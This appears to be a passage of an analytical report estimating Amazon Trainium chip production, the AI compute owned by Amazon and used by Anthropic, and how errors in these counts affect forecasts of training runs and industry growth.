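Marvell may still have a small part in Trainium production. Chan and colleagues assign 62,000 of the 100,000 wafers for 2026 to Annapurna and 26,000 to Alchip, which leaves 12,000. Their table gives Marvell 12,000 wafers of the type Trainium uses. They don't say these wafers are for Amazon, but the total only adds up if a company besides Annapurna and Alchip is packaging Trainium3.

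Alchip's sales are a poor guide to both the level and the growth of Trainium production. Morgan Stanley expects Alchip's output to double to 670,000 chips in 2027, while total Trainium3 production grows by 18%. Alchip now forecasts that its revenue will at least double in 2027, partly because it will get a larger share of its customer's orders, according to 三立新聞網's *AI ASIC放量！「這大廠」拿下北美CSP大單 目標價上看6850元* (2026).

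### The disagreement about 2024

The market research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. A SemiAnalysis production chart implies far fewer. It shows 2024 production of older chips equal to about 14% of all Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI converts to around 200,000 chips. Adding Epoch's estimate of 300,000 Trainium2 chips for 2024 gives a total of about 500,000.

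Epoch AI gives a range of 200,000 to 1 million for the older chips rather than choosing between the two estimates. It notes that Omdia didn't publish a breakdown and may have assumed many more Trainium2 chips.

Morgan Stanley's wafer figures can narrow this down a little. For 2024, Chan and colleagues list 18,000 wafers for Marvell and 16,000 for Amazon's chips from Alchip. If all of Marvell's wafers went to Amazon, they would make about 300,000 Trainium2 chips, in line with Epoch's estimate. The Alchip wafers were probably for the older chips, since Alchip's total fell to 5,000 in 2025 as Amazon phased those chips out. Making a million chips from 16,000 wafers would take 62 per wafer, more than twice the 27 that Morgan Stanley uses for Nvidia's H200. Making 200,000 would take only 12 or 13 per wafer, which seems low for a simpler chip than Trainium2. At 27 per wafer, Alchip's wafers would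 make about 430,000 chips, so SemiAnalysis's chart is probably closer to the truth than Omdia's estimate but may be too low.

TrendForce's forecast that Amazon's shipments of its own AI chips would more than double in 2025 also counts against Omdia's estimate. If Amazon shipped half a million in 2024, doubling means a little over a million in 2025, about what Epoch estimates. If it shipped 1.3 million, as Omdia estimates, doubling means more than 2.6 million, and Amazon would have had to deploy over a million of its old chips in 2025 alongside the new ones.

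In computing power, the 800,000 older chips in dispute amount to only about 160,000 H100e.

### Shipment figures from market researchers

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, forecasts in *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) that the industry will ship 25.95 million high-end cloud AI chips in 2027. Of these, 15.26 million would be custom chips, which companies like Google and Amazon design for themselves. Google would account for 8.01 million of the custom chips. The figure for Amazon is not public, but it is part of the remaining 7.25 million, which also includes chips from Meta, Microsoft and others.

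DIGITIMES's growth rates imply a 2026 total of about 3.8 million custom chips, excluding Google's, which would nearly double in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects Trainium to grow by only 18%. If Trainium grew as fast as these chips as a whole, Amazon would get over 3 million in 2027 instead of the 2 million Morgan Stanley forecasts. DIGITIMES names AWS and Google as companies that will sharply increase production, so it probably expects more Trainium chips than Morgan Stanley does. Its forecast dates from October, before Morgan Stanley's latest cut, but even Morgan Stanley's August forecast had Amazon's total growing by only about half.

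Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecasts that custom chip shipments will pass 15 million a year in 2028, a year later than DIGITIMES predicts. Given this disagreement about the whole market, forecasts for a single company are unlikely to be much more precise.

DIGITIMES's growth rates imply shipments of 3.4 million Google chips and 7.7 million Nvidia chips in 2026. Chan and colleagues estimate production at 4.1 million and 9.6 million, about 20 to 25% higher. One likely reason is that production runs ahead of shipments when output is growing, although the two firms may also count different chip models. If the gap is similar for Trainium3, 1.7 million chips produced would mean about 1.4 million shipped. TrendForce forecast in late 2025 that Amazon's shipments would rise by about 20% in 2026, which would bring them to 1.3 million if Epoch's total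 for 2025 is right.

### Why agreement between estimates can mislead

Three calculations put Amazon's 2026 deliveries of its own chips at 1.3 to 1.4 million, but they are much weaker evidence than three independent counts would be. The calculations based on Alchip's revenue and on DIGITIMES both start from Morgan Stanley's figure of 1.7 million, so if Morgan Stanley has the number of wafers wrong, both results are wrong by the same percentage. The calculation based on TrendForce's growth rate starts from Epoch's count, which depends on Amazon's announcement and SemiAnalysis's chart.

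Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's chips used 6% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. It calculates this by multiplying the chip volumes in its own sales data by the memory in each chip, so the estimate can't independently confirm its chip count. A Trainium2 has 96 gigabytes. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory for 1.2 million chips costs about $1.7 billion, or 5% of a $35 billion market. If Epoch AI had kept its higher January estimate of chip volumes, the same calculation would have given a much larger share without any sign of a mistake.

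TrendForce's estimate of Amazon's share is more useful because it doesn't come from Epoch's count. It is 8%, a third higher than Epoch's. That could mean Amazon had more chips than Epoch estimates. But Epoch's figure also leaves out memory that suppliers bought in advance, and those suppliers may have been stocking up for Trainium3.

Most of the models are available only to paying clients, so it is hard to tell how much the other estimates depend on one another. According to Xie and colleagues, subscribers to SemiAnalysis's model read about the fast Trainium3SR variant in early October, about two months before Amazon announced it. Analysts at other firms can subscribe too, and many of them talk to the same few suppliers in Taiwan. So several forecasts could be too high if, for example, Amazon reserved more wafers than it needed.

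Morgan Stanley also seeks business from the companies it writes about, as Chan and colleagues disclose, and they recommend shares in Alchip, whose revenue depends heavily on Trainium3. Both might encourage high forecasts, although the bank did cut its 2027 figure in December.

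## How much AI compute do Amazon and Anthropic have, and how do forecasters use the figures?

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon owned AI chips equal to roughly 2.5 million H100e and Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e. The two figures can't be added because many of the chips Anthropic uses belong to Amazon. Epoch therefore keeps two datasets. AI Chip Owners, released in April 2026, assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, while AI Chip Users, released in September 2026, assigns it to the AI developer that rents it.

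### What Amazon owns

Epoch AI assigns every Trainium chip to Amazon, so Amazon's Nvidia chips are the harder part of its total to estimate. Neither Amazon nor Nvidia discloses how many Amazon has bought. Epoch starts from Nvidia's total sales and estimates Amazon's share.

For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to large cloud providers, which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among them. Bloomberg's analysts put Amazon at 7.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025. Omdia estimated that Amazon bought 196,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, compared with Microsoft's 485,000, which Epoch converts to 7.4%. Epoch uses 7%. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Amazon's share of data-centre revenue is 7% ÷ 0.88, or about 8%.

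For 2025, Epoch raises Amazon's share to about 9% so that the cloud companies' shares add up to what Nvidia disclosed. It isn't clear how Epoch reaches 9%, since the two increases it describes for Amazon, of one and two percentage points, would bring the share to 11%. Epoch thinks a share of 5% or less is unlikely because Amazon reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which alone would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. A share of 15% would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta, given how much they invested.

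Large cloud companies also get more chips for their money. If they pay a fraction d less than other buyers and make up a fraction h of the market, then

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and the discount is 5 to 10%, they get 3 to 6% more chips than their share of revenue suggests.

Amazon has 2.5 million H100e of compute, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports Epoch's data. That places Amazon third, behind Google with about 5 million and Microsoft with just under 3.5 million, and ahead of Meta with 2.25 million. The article attributes about half of Amazon's compute to AMD chips, but this must be an error for Nvidia, because Epoch knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon.

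Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 0.92 million H100e, and its older chips add perhaps 0.1 million. Together, Amazon's own designs make up about 40% of its total compute. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which reports that Nvidia supplied most of the compute of every large American cloud company except Google.

Amazon's third place in the list is uncertain. Epoch AI treats Amazon and Google as equally large Nvidia customers in 2025, and it estimates Google's Nvidia chips at 1.2 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.95 to 1.6 million. If Amazon has about as many, its total is around 2.2 million, with a range of 2.0 to 2.6 million. Epoch's estimate for Meta, 2.3 million, is within that range. Epoch warns that overlapping intervals can mislead, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would move both companies' estimates in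 the same direction. An error in the Trainium count would change only Amazon's estimate. The January 2026 count of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips would put Amazon's total at about 3.2 million H100e, nearly as much as Microsoft's.

These totals include chips that are not yet running. Epoch estimates that about 70 to 75% of the compute owned by Google and Meta was operational at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, Amazon would have had 1.7 to 1.9 million H100e in operation. It rents part of this to customers and uses part for its own models and products. Amazon says Bedrock, which offers Claude and other models, runs most of its inference on Trainium.

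### What Anthropic uses

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute by multiplying the electrical power of the data centres Anthropic uses by the computing power per megawatt, rather than by counting chips. The inputs come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Input for the end of 2025 | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of computing equipment | 1,377 MW | 992–1,889 MW | An OpenAI memo |
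| Trainium2's share of that power | 52% | 35–70% | Size of Project Rainier |
| H100e per megawatt, Trainium2 | 754 | about 640–910 | Rated speed and an estimated 871 watts per chip |
| H100e per megawatt, Nvidia and Google chips | 977 | about 780–1,230 | Each company's mix of chips |

Putting the medians together gives

1,377 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

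The power figure accounts for most of that range. It comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. A company raising money has a reason to understate a rival's capacity, and Epoch allows for a larger error in this figure than in OpenAI's figure for itself. Trainium2's share matters much less. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e.

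The 52% may be too low. It implies 716 megawatts of Trainium2, or about 820,000 chips, but AWS had expected Anthropic to be using a million by the end of 2025. A million chips would need 871 megawatts, or 63% of the total. Using 63% in the formula gives 1.15 million H100e, only 3% less than with 52%, if OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's total power is right.

Judging by Anthropic's spending, the true number may be somewhat lower. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo puts its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic grew quickly late in the year. If its spending grew steadily from $2.5 billion in 2024, it reached an annual rate of about $11 billion by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic spent around $3 billion in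 the first quarter of 2026, which is consistent with that rate.

If $11 billion a year covered 1.19 million H100e, Anthropic would be paying about $1.05 per H100e per hour. Epoch uses $1.30 to $1.60 as the typical range for long contracts in August 2025, and at those prices $11 billion would cover only 0.8 to 1.0 million H100e. Trainium and Google's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, so Anthropic may well pay less than the typical price. Still, the spending figures fit the lower half of Epoch's interval better than the upper half.

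For the end of 2024, Epoch has no power figure for Anthropic and uses spending alone. It estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. OpenAI is the only frontier developer with a disclosed power figure for the end of 2023. Its 0.2 gigawatts correspond to about 103,000 H100e.

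| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

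By these medians, Anthropic's compute grew by a factor of 5.7, faster than that of the other four. But the earlier figure is based on spending and the later one on power. Using spending for both years would give roughly fourfold growth, about the same as OpenAI's.

Epoch counts the chips that serve Claude through Amazon's Bedrock and similar services as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them and books the revenue, though Anthropic may not be free to move them to research. Epoch estimates that they make up about 10% of Anthropic's total. In May 2026, Epoch still left them out and thought that including them would raise the total by about 25%.

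### Counting from the buildings up

SemiAnalysis instead starts with data centers. For its Datacenter Industry Model, a paid product, it uses satellite images to forecast each building's power quarter by quarter, then breaks the capacity down by AI developer and cloud provider. Its September 2025 report on Amazon and Anthropic used this model to describe a Trainium expansion of several gigawatts.

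Outsiders can check a building count and use it to see when new capacity is likely to arrive. Epoch's count covers only part of Anthropic's compute. Epoch estimates that the two large Trainium campuses in Indiana and Mississippi supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The medians of its power model imply about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2, which falls within that range, plus about 650,000 H100e of Nvidia and Google chips. Epoch has no comparable building count for the Nvidia and Google chips. It estimates their number by subtracting Trainium's share from the power figure in OpenAI's memo, so an error in the memo would probably affect mostly that estimate.

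### Gigawatts promised and gigawatts running

Anthropic's compute has grown a lot since the end of 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e, and part of a larger neighbouring data centre. Epoch estimates that the Indiana campus added another 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Adding just Colossus 1 and the Indiana expansion to Epoch's estimate for 2025 gives about 1.7 million H100e.

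Anthropic is also starting to own chips. It has ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPU v7 from Broadcom, and Broadcom's chief executive mentioned one gigawatt of compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch converts this to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025.

OpusClip's *AI Infrastructure News* (2026) describes the agreement for up to five gigawatts of Trainium as a ten-year commitment worth $100 billion, signed on 20 April 2026. Anthropic and Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt online by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch's model, Anthropic's Trainium2 chips drew about 0.7 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 0.9 if there were a million of them. Those chips may count towards the five gigawatts, so adding the commitment to existing capacity could count them twice.

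Five gigawatts of Trainium2 would provide about 3.8 million H100e. At the efficiency Epoch estimates for the newest buildings in Indiana, which probably hold Trainium3, the same power would provide about 5.2 million. Both figures assume that the five gigawatts all go to computing equipment. If the five gigawatts also cover cooling and other losses, the compute is smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, the range Epoch uses for OpenAI's power figures.

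OpenAI's two gigawatts of Trainium don't start until 2027. At the same efficiency, they would equal about 2.1 million H100e, more than all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

### From compute to training runs

Forecasters want to know how large a model a developer could train. The calculation is simple:

operations in a training run = H100e used × 1,979 trillion per second × utilisation × seconds

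If Anthropic had used a tenth of its end-2025 compute for one 90-day run at 35% utilisation (the fraction of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice), the run would have involved about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. If it had used half, the run would have been five times as large.

There is little public evidence on what share of a developer's compute to assume for a single training run. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000 H100s. That was about a third of the 100,000-chip cluster it had built for such work, and about 13% of the compute Epoch AI thinks Meta's frontier AI teams had at the end of 2024. In 2024, Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as many operations as GPT-4. A developer with a million H100e could run about 60 jobs of that size at once, which is consistent with Epoch AI's remark that it could run dozens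 at the scale of GPT-4.

The assumed share can therefore change the answer several-fold, more than even the January error in the Trainium count would. The type of chip matters too, because some developers need months to move a model from Nvidia chips to Trainium. A forecaster who treats Anthropic's whole H100e total as one pool probably overstates the largest run Anthropic could start at short notice.

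Most research compute goes to work other than the largest training runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other research, and that research and training together took about half of its compute in 2025. They took more than half of Anthropic's compute spending that year. If Anthropic's chips were split in a similar way, it had at least 600,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025, compared with about 900,000 for OpenAI. Researchers with more compute can test more ideas in parallel, so forecasters can use this number as one input when they estimate the pace of progress. However, they can't tell from chip counts how much faster research would go with twice the compute.

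### How long can the leading developers keep growing?

The forecast in Epoch's May 2026 article draws on total chip sales, including Trainium. Epoch estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that they have been growing faster than the rest of the industry.

In its illustration, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's merely triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so

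years to reach a share S = ln(S ÷ 20%) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3)

They reach 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after nearly five. From then on, they can't grow much faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch calculates that continuing to quadruple would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

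Epoch expects progress to continue after that point. Even with constant investment, the number of chips would keep growing, the chips would still improve, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they have. Epoch's two growth rates are based on only a few years of data.

Trainium affects this forecast mainly through the world total. Epoch estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were operational if installation takes three months. Epoch once overestimated Trainium2 by roughly 0.7 million H100e. Adding that amount back would lower the two companies' share slightly and postpone the 80% mark by less than two months. The assumed installation time matters far more. If chips take six months to install, only 12 million H100e were operational, and the two companies reach 80% a year earlier.

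### What the January error was worth

Epoch's January count of Trainium2 chips was 1.1 million too high, or about 0.73 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder reported a world total of over 15 million H100e from the same data release, so the error was about 5% of the total.

In a field that grows this quickly, it is useful to express an error as time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a quantity grows at that rate and an estimate is too high by a factor k, the estimate runs ahead of reality by

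ln(k) ÷ ln(3.3) years

| Quantity | Factor by which the January count would overstate it | Time ahead of reality |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | 1.05 | about two weeks |
| Amazon's AI compute | 1.29 | two and a half months |
| Anthropic's compute, if built up from the Trainium count | 1.46 | nearly four months |
| Trainium2 fleet | 1.8 | six months |

The Anthropic row is based on the assumption that the company uses 75% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The Trainium2 row matches the delivery estimates. Epoch's January series reached 1.35 million chips by mid-2025, and its revised series reached about the same number at the end of that year.

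Two weeks makes a negligible difference to a forecast of world compute, but six months would matter to someone estimating when Anthropic had enough Trainium chips for a particular training run, because Anthropic's compute may have more than doubled in the second half of 2025.
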